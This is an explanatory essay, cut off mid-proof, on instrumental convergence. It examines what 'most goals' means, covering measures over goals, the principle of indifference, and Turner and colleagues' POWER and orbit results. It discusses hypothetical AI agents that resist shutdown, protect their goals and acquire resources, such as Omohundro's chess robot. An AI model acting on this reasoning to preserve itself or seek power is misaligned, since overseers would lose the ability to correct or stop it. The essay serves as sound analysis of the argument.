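# What "most goals" means in claims about convergent instrumental subgoals

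## The claim and its quantifier

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same subgoals, such as staying in operation, gathering resources and gaining power. The thesis is mostly about artificial agents. It matters in AI safety because, if it is true, people can predict some of a capable AI system's behavior before they know its goals, including unwelcome behavior such as resisting shutdown or competing with people for resources. Defenders of the thesis usually say it holds for "most goals", "almost any goal" or "a wide range of goals". There are infinitely many possible goals, so these phrases have no definite meaning until someone specifies how to count goals or how much weight to give each one.

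A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental subgoal* is something the agent wants because it helps achieve a final goal. If a woman's final goal is to be at a friend's wedding in another city, then a train ticket, a charged phone and money for the fare are instrumental subgoals. Money would also help someone whose final goal is to play the cello well or to breed orchids. A subgoal that helps with many different final goals is *convergent*.

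A *utility function* represents an agent's final goals by giving each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Say the woman gives 10 to arriving on time, 6 to arriving late and 0 to missing the wedding. The train gives her a 90% chance of arriving on time and a 10% chance of missing the whole thing. The car gives her a 60% chance of arriving on time and a 40% chance of arriving late. The *expected utility* of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

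- train: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9
- car: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4

An *expected utility maximizer* picks the option with the highest expected utility, so she takes the train. A guest who minded lateness less, rating it 9, would get 9.6 for the car and would drive. The two guests agree on all the facts and probabilities, but one needs a train ticket and the other needs a full tank of fuel.

Much of the work on instrumental convergence models AI agents as expected utility maximizers. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, calls this a substantive assumption, but one about how an agent chooses means to its ends. It doesn't restrict the ends themselves, so any ranking of outcomes, however odd, counts as a possible goal.

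### The original statements

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper for a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence, argued that certain "drives" will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design". A drive, in this sense, is a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Omohundro's systems will:

- model their own operation and improve themselves
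- clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions
- approximate rational economic behaviour
- protect their utility functions from modification, and the systems that measure utility from corruption
- protect themselves from harm
- acquire resources and use them efficiently

In *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) illustrates self-protection with a robot that only wants to play chess. If someone switches the robot off, it plays no more chess. Any action that lets this happen therefore scores very low by the robot's own utility function, so the robot will act to prevent it. The same argument applies to any goal that the robot can serve only while it is running. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) later reduced the argument to a single conditional about chess and being turned off, and complained that very smart people still disputed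 it. The conditional is hard to dispute, but it covers only one goal, and a person can accept it and still ask how many other goals the robot can serve only while it is running. Omohundro introduces the quantifier when generalising, for instance in the remark that more space, time, energy and matter help "for almost all goals".

Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the thesis its usual wording. Bostrom wrote that several instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's present final goals), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. His list largely overlaps with Omohundro's, but not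 completely. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to remove all its irrationalities, if this took few enough resources, because other agents could exploit them. Bostrom saw no strong general reason for that, since an agent that never meets a clever bookmaker loses little by having some incoherent beliefs.

Bostrom's sentence has two quantifiers, one over goals and one over situations, and his own discussion limits both. The argument for self-preservation assumes a final goal that extends some way into the future, so it does not cover goals that concern only the present. The subgoals also matter less in some situations. A software agent that can copy itself need not care much about losing one copy, an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and a latecomer may find that its rivals already hold all the resources within reach. Bostrom also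 suggests that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent goal for people in contemporary societies, which is true only because those societies have tax offices.

"A wide range" is also a weaker phrase than "most". Left-handed people come from a wide range of countries, ages and occupations, but they are a small minority. Bostrom doesn't keep strictly to the weaker phrase. Just before the formal statement, he writes of objectives useful for "almost any final goal". Later writers have often kept the stronger phrase. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) collects several restatements, including one by Richard Ngo and Adam Bales in which the subgoals are useful for almost any final goal. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, uses "virtually any terminal goal". LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, a community reference page, goes from "almost all possible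 final goals" to the conclusion that all advanced AIs will pursue the subgoals, but later lists exceptions, such as an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

A commenter on the post *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* defends the stronger wording. The commenter argues that goals that looked harmless, such as putting one strawberry on a plate and then doing nothing else, turned out not to work once people examined the details. Early writers would therefore have been justified in making a claim about the vast majority of possible goals, even if they claimed only "a wide range". These failures are some evidence that harmless goals are hard to specify. They are much weaker evidence about the share of all possible goals that are harmful, because people tried only the few goals they could think of and put into a sentence.

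### Useful to have, rational to pursue

In the same sentence, Bostrom also infers what agents will do from what would help them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, separates the two. The *convergent instrumental value thesis* is the claim that power, technology, resources and so on would likely be useful for a superintelligent agent to have. Gallow keeps the name *instrumental convergence thesis* for the claim that it will likely be rational for the agent to pursue them. Thorstad makes nearly the same distinction, using the names Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit.

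The claim about pursuit does not follow from the claim about usefulness. Gallow gives the example of being a billionaire, which might help Gallow achieve any number of ends. But Gallow is not at all likely to try to become one, because the time it would take is worth more to Gallow than the wealth, and the attempt could easily fail. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on what the pursuit requires, how likely it is to succeed, what happens if it fails and what else the agent could be doing. The wedding guest would find a private jet useful, but she would be foolish to spend the week before the wedding trying to get one.

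Saying that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain resources can mean either that resources would be useful to it once it had them, or that it would be rational for it to pursue them. Gallow complains that people establish the first claim, which is easier, and then draw conclusions about behaviour that require the second. The first claim can be true by definition. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and at no cost, then more of it is useful whatever the ends. But then nobody can tell what counts as power for a given agent without knowing what the agent wants.

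A common reply is that a superintelligent agent could get resources and technology at so little cost that the gap would close. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so assuming low costs already assumes something about the agent's desires. That seems right, but it does not fully answer the reply. Bostrom argues that with mature technology, an agent could launch one self-reproducing space probe and then keep expanding with very few further resources. The cost would then fall for an agent that minds spending resources only because it could have used them elsewhere, but not for one that wants something incompatible with pursuing resources and technology. Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible, so any time it spends developing advanced technology delays the milk.

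Thorstad doubts the inference for a different reason: agents usually have more than one goal. Money is useful for many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. (Thorstad adds that the argument for an AI catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that agents would pursue such subgoals to a catastrophic degree.) The example is compatible with modelling agents as expected utility maximizers, since a utility function can represent all of these concerns at once. But if "goal" means just one of an agent's concerns, then showing that money serves most goals shows little about what an agent with many concerns will do.

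### Three readings of "most"

Suppose the claim is about pursuit, and that "goal" means everything the agent cares about, summed up in one utility function. "Most goals make it rational to pursue resources" can still mean at least three things.

"Most" can express a *count*, meaning that more than half of all possible goals give an agent reason to pursue resources. It can express a *degree of belief*, meaning that someone who does not know an agent's goal should think it more likely than not that the agent will pursue resources. Or it can express a *frequency*, meaning that more than half of the AI systems people actually build will pursue resources.

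Nearly all possible sequences of letters long enough to fill a book are gibberish, but hardly any of the books in a library are. A person who knows only that some such sequence exists might reasonably bet that it is gibberish. Once they learn that it came from a library shelf, the sensible bet is that it isn't. The proportion of possible sequences that are gibberish is no longer relevant to the bet, even though it hasn't changed.

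All three readings appear in Bostrom's paper. The phrase "wide range of final goals" expresses a count, and the claim that "many intelligent agents" are likely to act expresses a frequency. The degree of belief appears where he lists ways to predict a superintelligence's motives. If its designers are competent, we can predict that it will have the goal they intended. If it is a digital copy of a human mind, it may inherit human motives. Convergent instrumental reasons allow some prediction even without detailed knowledge of its final goals. So Bostrom's scheme includes information about an agent's goals beyond the range of possible ones, and anyone who has that information should use it.

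Tarsney, who works explicitly with degrees of belief, paraphrases "most final goals" by imagining an instrumentally rational agent with randomly generated goals and asking whether it would be more likely than not to pursue the subgoal. The randomness represents the observer's ignorance, so the paraphrase doesn't assume that AI developers choose goals at random.

Other writers switch between readings without saying so. Omohundro admits a few exceptions to the rule that systems protect their utility functions. One is a system whose utility is the total time its stored utility function has the value zero. Such a system does best by rewriting that function. Omohundro sets the case aside as obscure and "probably not the sort of system we want to design". That is a good reason to exclude it if the claim is about the systems people will build, but not if the claim is about possible goals, which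 include goals nobody wants to build.

### From possible goals to probable ones

People often move from the count to the other readings through the *orthogonality thesis*, which Bostrom states in the same paper. He argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. For example, an extremely intelligent agent might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows for some weak constraints (an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long), and he explains in a footnote that the thesis is about what is logically possible and does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence some arbitrary goal.

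Understood this way, the thesis answers one objection, that a sufficiently intelligent system would have to adopt humane or moral values. It keeps the strange goals in the set of possible goals but doesn't assign a probability to any of them.

Readers often take the orthogonality thesis to claim more than bare possibility. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes that claim from two stronger ones, that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI and that intelligence and motivation are almost entirely independent. The post partly blames the name, since many people understand "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In an informal poll for the post, 14 of 16 people answered that the thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. With different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are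 tiny, and a comment posted under the reworded poll may have swayed the answers, so the polls are poor evidence of how common the stronger reading is. A remark by Robert Miles, also quoted in the post, shows the move from possibility to likelihood more clearly. Miles asks why anyone should expect to hit the target without a specific reason to think that we will be sampling from a tiny section of an enormously broad space. He is already treating building an AI as a draw from the space of possible goals.

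Even if intelligence and goals were fully independent, it would not follow that goals are spread evenly over everything possible. Independence means that an observer learns nothing new about a system's goals from learning how intelligent it is. If every AI system anyone ever built, clever or stupid, wanted only to deliver milk, intelligence and goals would be perfectly independent, but the goals would not be spread out at all. Bostrom does not assume an even spread either. He thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, than one with human-like values, which is a claim about which goals are likely to occur in practice.

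So the step from possible goals to probable ones needs a further premise. Gallow grants one for the sake of argument: without careful planning, we should treat an AI's desires as a random sample from all possible desires. Gallow also notes a reason to doubt this premise, which is that a system trained for a particular task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want any other particular thing. Tarsney's reconstruction of the argument for catastrophic risk relies less on orthogonality, combining it with the difficulty of alignment, that is, of giving a system the goals its developers intend. If agents with most possible goals tend to seek power, and developers cannot easily check that they have trained the tendency out, then they should not be extremely confident before deployment that their system lacks it. This conclusion is much weaker than the claim that most AI systems will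 seek power, and it does not require knowing how often each goal occurs. It still requires that the tendency holds for most possible goals, and that "most" is based on some reasonable way of weighing those goals.

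## Why an infinite set of goals needs a measure

If 60 out of 100 guests take the train, most of them do, because 60 is more than half of the total. An infinite set of goals has no total to take half of, and comparing the sizes of infinite groups does not help. Gallow proves that whenever two actions differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many possible goals favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. Reversing the sign of every number in a utility function that favours the first action produces one that favours the second, so the two groups can be paired off one to one.

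Pairing each goal that favours an action with one that doesn't fails to show that the goals split evenly. One can pair each odd number with one even number (1 with 2, 3 with 4) or with two (1 with 2 and 4, 3 with 6 and 8), and neither pairing leaves any number out. So pairing doesn't establish what share of the whole numbers are even, or what share of goals favour an action.

A *measure over goals* solves this problem by giving each set of goals a weight, with the set of all goals having weight 1. "Most goals favour gathering resources" then means that the set of goals favouring it has a weight of more than half. By the standard definition, a measure is also *countably additive*, which means that the weight of a collection of non-overlapping sets is the sum of their weights, even if the sets form an endless list.

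We can't give every goal the same weight if the goals form an infinite list. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains, equal weights on an infinite list of possibilities add up to zero if each weight is zero and to infinity if each is positive, however small, so they can never add up to 1. The same problem rules out a uniform distribution over all real-valued utilities, even for a single outcome. If we divide the number line into intervals of length 1, a uniform distribution would have to give each of these infinitely many intervals the same weight.

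Some mathematicians have never accepted countable additivity, and without it a uniform weighting of the whole number line exists. But that weighting gives every interval of finite length weight zero, so anyone who used it would have to be certain that the utility of an outcome lies outside any finite range they could name. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, also worries that giving up countable additivity would leave probability theory too weak.

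A more common solution is to limit the range. Adding a constant to all of an agent's utilities, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change its choices. Tarsney, who assumes finitely many outcomes, can therefore put every utility between 0 and 1 without excluding any preferences. A uniform distribution over that range does exist, but so do infinitely many other distributions, and someone has to choose one.

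### Treating all possibilities alike

The traditional reason for choosing the uniform distribution is the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities if you have no reason to favour one over another. It works well in simple cases. If a prize is behind one of three doors and you know nothing else, the probability that it is behind the first is 1/3.

It works less well for quantities that vary continuously. In *Indifference*, a chapter of a 1989 book, van Fraassen describes a factory that makes iron cubes with edges up to 2 cm long. If all lengths are equally likely, the probability that a cube's edge is at most 1 cm is 1/2. But an edge of at most 1 cm means a face of at most 1 square centimetre, and the faces can be as large as 4 square centimetres, so if all areas are equally likely, the probability is 1/4. If all volumes are equally likely, it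 is 1/8. The three descriptions are equivalent, and a person who knows nothing else about the factory has no reason to prefer one of them.

Utilities have the same problem. The wedding guest gave 10 to arriving on time and 0 to missing the wedding. With the probabilities given earlier, she drives if she gives arriving late more than 7.5. If an observer knows only that this value is between 5 and 10, and treats all values in that range as equally likely, the probability that she drives is 1/2. But the observer could also describe her by the ratio of what she loses by arriving late instead of on time to what she would lose by missing the wedding instead of arriving late. This ratio is between 0 and 1, and she drives if it is below 1/3. If all ratios are equally likely, the probability that she drives is 1/3.

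Some philosophers reply that such questions are incomplete. Shackel discusses Louis Marinoff's version of this reply, which concerns an older puzzle by Joseph Bertrand about how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if you fix one end of the chord and choose the other end evenly around the circle. It is 1/2 if you choose the chord's distance from the centre evenly, and 1/4 if you choose its midpoint evenly over the disc. According to Marinoff, these are answers to different questions.

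Van Fraassen objects that this kind of reply abandons the principle of indifference. The principle was supposed to turn an incomplete description into a definite problem, but if someone first has to say which quantity is uniform, the problem is already definite. The objection seems right, but Marinoff's advice is still good for anyone who writes about "most goals". A writer who names a measure has made a definite claim, though they can't say that the measure follows from knowing nothing.

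The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to save the principle with symmetries. If a problem leaves out a detail, changing that detail should not change the answer. Bertrand didn't give the size or position of the circle, so the answer should be the same for every circle, and Jaynes showed that this leads to 1/2. The same approach works for the cubes if the unit of length is irrelevant. The right measure then gives the range from 1 to 10 the same weight as the range from 10 to 100. Given that an edge is between 1 and 3 cm, the probability that it is at most 2 cm is log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63, and the calculation with areas gives the same result.

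Jaynes's method fails for mixtures. Suppose a glass holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. Van Fraassen shows that the probability that at least half of it is water is about 0.27 if one applies the log-uniform measure to the share of water, and 0.5 if one applies it to the ratio of wine to water. Jaynes conceded that he could not resolve this case. The wedding guest's case has the same form, with the value of arriving late in place of the amount of water. Shackel argues that Jaynes didn't fully solve the chord problem either, because his solution is correct for straws thrown onto a circle but not for random chords in general.

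Shackel also considers averaging over all the measures, but objects that an average needs weights. One would therefore need a measure over the measures, and the same problem would arise again.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of the principle say that a person in complete ignorance should use a range of probabilities or none at all. Applied to goals, this suggests accepting a claim about "most goals" only if it holds on every reasonable measure. Tarsney defines convergence in roughly this way, requiring it to hold for every distribution that meets a few conditions. One condition is that swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change any probabilities.

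Even if the principle always gave a single answer, that answer might not match how often things happen. In the eighteenth century, the Comte de Buffon used it to calculate how often a dropped needle will cross one of a set of parallel lines, and experiments confirm his answer. But physics has three standard ways of counting the arrangements of particles, and each treats a different set of cases as equally likely. One is correct for photons, another is correct for electrons, and the third is not correct for any known particle. The principle alone could not have shown this. If "most goals" is a claim about the AI systems that people actually build, then choosing the measure is an empirical question too.

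### Some candidate measures

The most common choice is to draw the utility of each outcome independently from the same distribution, often uniform between 0 and 1. Statisticians call such draws *independent and identically distributed*, or IID. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) points out that the uniform distribution is the maximum-entropy distribution, meaning roughly the most spread out. This holds only for a fixed range. If the mean and variance are fixed instead, the maximum-entropy distribution is the normal distribution, or bell curve. So entropy can equally well justify IID normal values, and there is no general theory of which constraint to use.

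A goal can also have a *single prized outcome*, which has utility 1 while all other outcomes have utility 0. If there are finitely many outcomes, one can make each equally likely to be the prize. Turner and colleagues include reward functions of this kind, which reward only one state of the environment. The reverse is a goal with a single bad outcome and all others equally good.

All of these measures treat the outcomes alike, but they can disagree completely about what most agents will do. Take guests who rank being on time first, being late second and missing the wedding last (allowing ties), and draw their utilities from each measure:

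| Measure | Share of guests who drive |
|---|---|
| IID uniform | 25% |
| IID normal | about 23% |
| Single prized outcome | 0% |
| Single bad outcome | 100% |

With uniform draws, the value of being late is equally likely to fall anywhere between the other two, so it is above 7.5 a quarter of the time. With normal draws, it is a little more likely to be near the middle. A guest who only values being on time takes the train, because it gives her a 90% chance of arriving on time and the car gives her 60%. A guest who only cares about not missing the wedding takes the car, because it always gets her there.

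In an online discussion of *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow agrees that the distribution over desires is the natural place to object to the paper's argument. Gallow chose the most natural distribution available and asks critics which one they would use instead. It is reasonable to ask this of anyone who says "most goals". But the disagreement in the table means a result for one natural distribution may not hold for another.

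IID measures also give unrelated utilities to nearly identical outcomes, such as a world with a million paperclips and the same world with a million and one. Learning how much an agent values a hundred outcomes therefore doesn't help you predict how much it values the next one. Schwarz describes a similar problem with ravens in *Simplicity and indifference*. Suppose there are 1,000 ravens, each black or white, and the first 100 you see are black. If every colouring was initially equally likely, the probability that all the ravens are black is only 1 in 2<sup>900</sup>.

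Schwarz addresses this problem by giving simpler hypotheses more probability. This follows Ray Solomonoff, who measured the complexity of a hypothesis by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. Applied to goals, such a measure gives far more weight to "the more paperclips, the better" than to a long list of unrelated utilities.

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses programs to define the thesis itself. The test has four steps:

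1. Choose a simple programming language, such as Python 2 without most of its system libraries, and a simple way of writing its programs as strings of bits.
2. Take all the programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long.
3. Keep those that work as utility functions. Such a program has to turn a description of an outcome into a number in a realistic amount of time, and a realistic amount of computing power has to be enough to search for plans that score well.
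4. Ask whether, for at least 90% of these, the best plan that one can find is of a certain kind, such as a plan that involves gathering resources.

If so, that kind of plan is convergent. Arbital calls the 90% threshold arbitrary, and the last step relies on intuitive judgment instead of a calculation. Because that step is about the best plan, it tests what an agent would pursue, not just what would be useful to it.

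This version avoids the problem of infinity because there are only finitely many programs of these lengths, but it is less clear that it favours simple goals. About half of the bit strings in the range are exactly 1,000 bits long, and more than 99.9% are longer than 990 bits, so a simple goal gets a large share only if many long programs compute it. This happens, for instance, if the language ignores everything after a stop command. A goal with a 50-bit program then also has 2<sup>950</sup> programs of 1,000 bits, which differ only in the ignored part. This advantage disappears if programs that compute the same function count only once. Arbital doesn't specify which way to count.

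The filter also lets through programs that give every outcome the same number. These can be very short, and they rank no plan above any other. Tarsney gives such utility functions a total weight of zero, reasoning that a system with such a function has, in effect, no goals. Arbital's test probably needs a similar rule.

The result also depends on the programming language. As Schwarz points out, a single letter can express any theory in a suitably contrived language. For example, a language could make every program that starts with a 1 compute "the fewer resources used, the better" and treat every program that starts with a 0 as ordinary Python. At least half of the programs that pass the filter would then have a goal that opposes gathering resources, so the share that favors it couldn't reach 90%.

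Arbital's requirement that the language be simple is meant to exclude cases like this, but it needs a definition of a simple language. Schwarz thinks there must be a privileged language for measuring simplicity, but admits to not knowing how to define it. There is a mathematical limit on how much the choice of language matters. If a program can translate one language into another, switching between them lengthens the shortest program for a goal by at most the length of the translator. But a translator for Python is much longer than 1,000 bits, so this limit doesn't help with programs as short as Arbital's.

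Arbital does give a reason to expect that most of the programs favour gathering resources. To be content with few resources, an agent needs a goal that it can achieve with limited effort in a limited region, as well as a penalty for having a large impact on the world. Arbital argues that most utility functions won't have both. This is plausible for ordinary languages, since both conditions take extra code. Arbital states the conclusion only for "this language and measure", and says that it does not predict what developers will build. (Whether neural networks favour simple goals in a similar way is a separate question about training.)

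### One outcome or a choice among several

One useful result holds for many of these measures at once. Suppose that one option leads to a single outcome, A, and the other leads to a free choice among *k* other outcomes. For example, a robot might either let someone switch it off or stay on and choose one of *k* things to do. Suppose also that the measure has two properties. It is *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping utilities between outcomes changes no probabilities, and two outcomes never have the same utility. Then the share of goals that favour the choice is *k*/(*k* + 1). The proof is short:

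1. An agent with a choice will pick its favourite outcome, so the choice is worth as much to it as the best of the *k* outcomes. The agent therefore prefers the choice unless A is the best of all *k* + 1 outcomes. This step assumes that choosing costs nothing, that the agent is certain to get what it picks and that its goal won't change in the meantime.
2. Since there are no ties, exactly one of the *k* + 1 outcomes is the best. Their probabilities of being the best therefore add up to 1.
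3. Since the measure is exchangeable, swapping A with any other outcome makes no difference to these probabilities. So they are all equal, and each is 1/(*k* + 1).
4. A is therefore the best outcome for a share 1/(*k* + 1) of goals. The rest, *k*/(*k* + 1), favour the choice.

For three values of *k*:

- *k* = 1: each of the two outcomes is the best for half of the goals, so there is no majority.
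- *k* = 2: there are six possible rankings of the three outcomes, all equally likely. A comes first in two of them, so 2/3 of goals favour the choice.
- *k* = 9: A is the best of ten outcomes for 1/10 of goals, so 9/10 favour the choice. This just reaches Arbital's threshold.

The proof does not require the utilities to be independent, and it works whether they are uniformly or normally distributed. It also avoids the problem with the cubes, because it uses only the ranking of the outcomes, which stays the same if you replace every utility between 0 and 1 by its square. But it depends on how finely you divide the outcomes, because splitting one outcome into several changes *k*. It also applies only when the agent is certain to get the outcome it picks. The wedding guests were choosing between gambles, so the size of their utilities mattered as well as the ranking.

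The claim that most goals favour the choice depends on the rule against ties. Suppose there are 1,000 outcomes, each goal makes one of them the prize, and the choice is among nine. Then 0.9% of goals favour the choice, 0.1% favour A, and the other 99% are indifferent because the prize is somewhere else. Among the goals that favour either option, 9/10 still favour the choice, but they are no longer most goals.

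Measures based on simplicity generally aren't exchangeable, because swapping the utilities of two outcomes can make the shortest program for a goal longer. If half the weight belongs to goals that rank A highest, at most half can favour the choice, however large *k* is. So someone who weights goals by simplicity can't rely on the 9/10 figure and needs to show separately that simple goals don't tend to favour A, which in the robot's case means being switched off.

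## Counting the rearrangements of a reward function

We can compare a goal with its variants even if we can't defend any one measure over goals. Suppose a robot's goal assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to three outcomes. There are six ways to assign these values to the outcomes, and we can count how many of the six make it best for the robot to stay on. Turner and colleagues based a theory on counts of this kind.

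Early versions of the theory assumed IID rewards, as Turner explains in the post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. Turner imagines a sceptic who names a reward function that makes the supposedly bad state the best one, and who concludes that instrumental convergence is subjective. Turner replied that few reward functions do this if rewards are IID, but also wrote that nobody should expect IID rewards in realistic tasks, so the sceptic could reject the assumption. A later note on the post explains that the theorems no longer need IID rewards because they now count rearrangements.

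### What an agent can do in an environment

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) models an environment as states, actions and the probabilities of moving from one state to another, which depend only on the present state and the agent's action. Turner and colleagues assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent always knows which state it is in. A *reward function* gives each state a number, which the agent collects at every time step it spends there. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state.

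The *discount rate*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the agent cares about later rewards. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now counts for γ<sup>t</sup> of its full value. If γ is 0.5, a reward one step away counts for half and a reward two steps away for a quarter. The agent cares about little beyond the next step when γ is close to 0, and almost as much about the distant future as about the present when γ is close to 1. An *optimal policy* has the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

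The paper's main example has eight states. From the start, the agent can go in three directions:

- **Up** leads to a *terminal state*, which the agent can never leave.
- **Left** leads to an entry state and then to L1 or L2. The agent can stay at L1 forever, but from L2 it has to go back to L1.
- **Right** leads to an entry state and then to R1 or R2. The agent can stay at either one forever or move between them.

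A *visit distribution* is how often a policy takes the agent to each state, with later visits discounted in the same way as rewards. With γ = 0.5, an agent that starts at L1 and stays there makes 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 discounted visits to L1. If it alternates between L1 and L2 instead, it makes 4/3 discounted visits to L1 and 2/3 to L2. The value of a policy is each state's discounted visits times its reward, added up over all states. With a reward of 3 at L1 and 6 at L2, staying has a value of 6 and alternating has a value of 8.

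The set of visit distributions from a state therefore lists what the agent can do from there, and it doesn't depend on the reward function. Some of these distributions are never strictly better than all the others, whatever the reward function. Alternating between R1 and R2, for example, can't beat staying at whichever has the higher reward. Turner and colleagues call such distributions *dominated*, and several of their results ignore them.

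### Optimality probability and POWER

Given a distribution over reward functions, the *optimality probability* of an action is the probability that at least one optimal policy takes it, so actions that tie for best all count as optimal. With IID rewards and γ = 0, left and right have the same optimality probability, because the agent compares only the rewards one step away. If the left entry state is certain to have a reward of 1 and every other state a reward of 0, then with γ = 0.5, for example, left has an optimality probability of 1 and right has 0.

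Optimality probability is about actions. Turner and colleagues measure how good a state is for achieving goals in general with a quantity they call *POWER*, in capitals to distinguish it from the ordinary notion:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*<sub>r</sub>(*s*, γ) − *r*(*s*)]

Here *r* is the reward function, *V*<sub>r</sub>(*s*, γ) is the value of an optimal policy that starts in state *s*, and E is the average over the distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts *r*(*s*), the reward for being in *s* at the start, because the agent cannot control it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the discounted total into an average per step. Without this factor, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

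If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, three of the states in the example have these values:

| State | What the agent can do | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal state | Stay | 1/2 |
| L1 | Stay, or visit L2 every other step | From 2/3 (γ near 0) down to 7/12 (γ near 1) |
| R1 | Stay, or move to R2 and stay there | 2/3 |

In the terminal state the agent gets the same random reward at every step, which is 1/2 on average. At R1 it can choose the higher of two random rewards, which is 2/3 on average. With *k* lasting options one step away, POWER is *k*/(*k* + 1). This equals the share of goals that favour a choice among *k* outcomes over a single alternative, because the average of the best of *k* uniform draws is also the probability that one more draw would be lower than the best. Unlike that share, POWER changes if the draws are normal instead of uniform.

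The action that leads to more POWER is not always optimal for most reward functions. In one environment in the paper's appendix, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going northeast leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3. But for independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, north is optimal with probability 1/3 and northeast with probability 2/3. POWER depends on the average of the best achievable values, so an action can lead to high POWER even if it is suboptimal for most reward functions. In another environment, from *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the agent can move to a dead end or to a state that leaves it one more choice. When rewards are drawn IID from a distribution that makes high rewards more common than low ones, the dead end is optimal about 91% of the time at one discount rate.

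POWER also depends on the distribution. If we are certain that only the terminal state has a reward, then the terminal state has the most POWER, even though an agent there can only stay. So the definition alone doesn't show that R1 gives an agent more power than the terminal state does.

### Orbits

Turner and colleagues deal with this by considering a reward function's *orbit*, the set of all reward functions obtained by rearranging its values among the states. In the eight-state example, a reward function with eight different values has 40,320 members in its orbit. One that gives 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest has only eight, one for each state that can receive the 1. Distributions over reward functions also have orbits. An IID distribution is the only member of its orbit because it treats all states alike.

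The smallest interesting case has one end state, A, on the left and two, B and C, on the right. Suppose the agent cares only about where it ends up, and the three values are 10, 5 and 0. These are the six rearrangements:

| A (left) | B (right) | C (right) | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
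| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Four of the six rearrangements favour going right. The count would be the same for any three different numbers, such as 10, 9.99 and 0. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) lists the same six for a simplified Pac-Man game that ends in death, a cherry or an apple.

The discount rate can change the count. Suppose the agent has to pass through a fork on its way to B or C, and the start and the fork also have rewards. If all five rewards are different, they can be rearranged in 120 ways. An agent with γ close enough to 1 goes right in 80 of them, which is again two thirds. An agent with γ close enough to 0 compares only A with the fork, so it goes right in 60, or half.

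Turner and colleagues use orbits to define "most". One quantity is greater than or equal to another *for most* distributions if, within every orbit, the first is larger at least as often as the second is. For example, the first might be the optimality probability of going right and the second that of going left. The definition also covers individual reward functions, because we can treat each one as a distribution that assigns it a probability of 1.

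### Matching each reward function with a partner

The table suggests how to prove such a result without listing every case. Swapping the values of A and B turns each reward function that favours left into one that favours right. The first row becomes the third, and the second becomes the fourth. Two of the paper's propositions generalise this idea.

*Proposition 6.6* applies when swapping some pairs of states turns every undominated visit distribution from one state into a visit distribution from another. The second state then offers a copy of every option worth taking from the first, and at every discount rate it has at least as much POWER as the first for most distributions over reward functions. For example, swapping L1 with R1 and L2 with R2 shows that R1 offers such a copy of L1's options.

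*Proposition 6.9* compares two actions, such as left and right in the eight-state example. If the visit distributions after going right contain a copy of those after going left, then for most distributions:

- Right leads to at least as much POWER as left, provided that an agent that goes left can't return to the start.
- Right is at least as likely as left to be optimal, provided that the agent can get into the two regions only by going left or right at the start.

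The eight-state example meets both conditions. The argument for an individual reward function goes like this:

1. Take a reward function that makes left optimal but not right. Swap the reward of each state on the left with that of its counterpart on the right.
2. Every option that going left used to offer now has an equally good copy on the right. So the best option on the right is worth at least as much as the best option on the left was before.
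3. Each option on the left is now worth what its copy on the right was worth before. So the best option on the left is worth no more than the best option on the right was.
4. Left was strictly better than right before the swap, so right is strictly better than left after it. Going up is worth the same as before, so it is still not as good as the best option.
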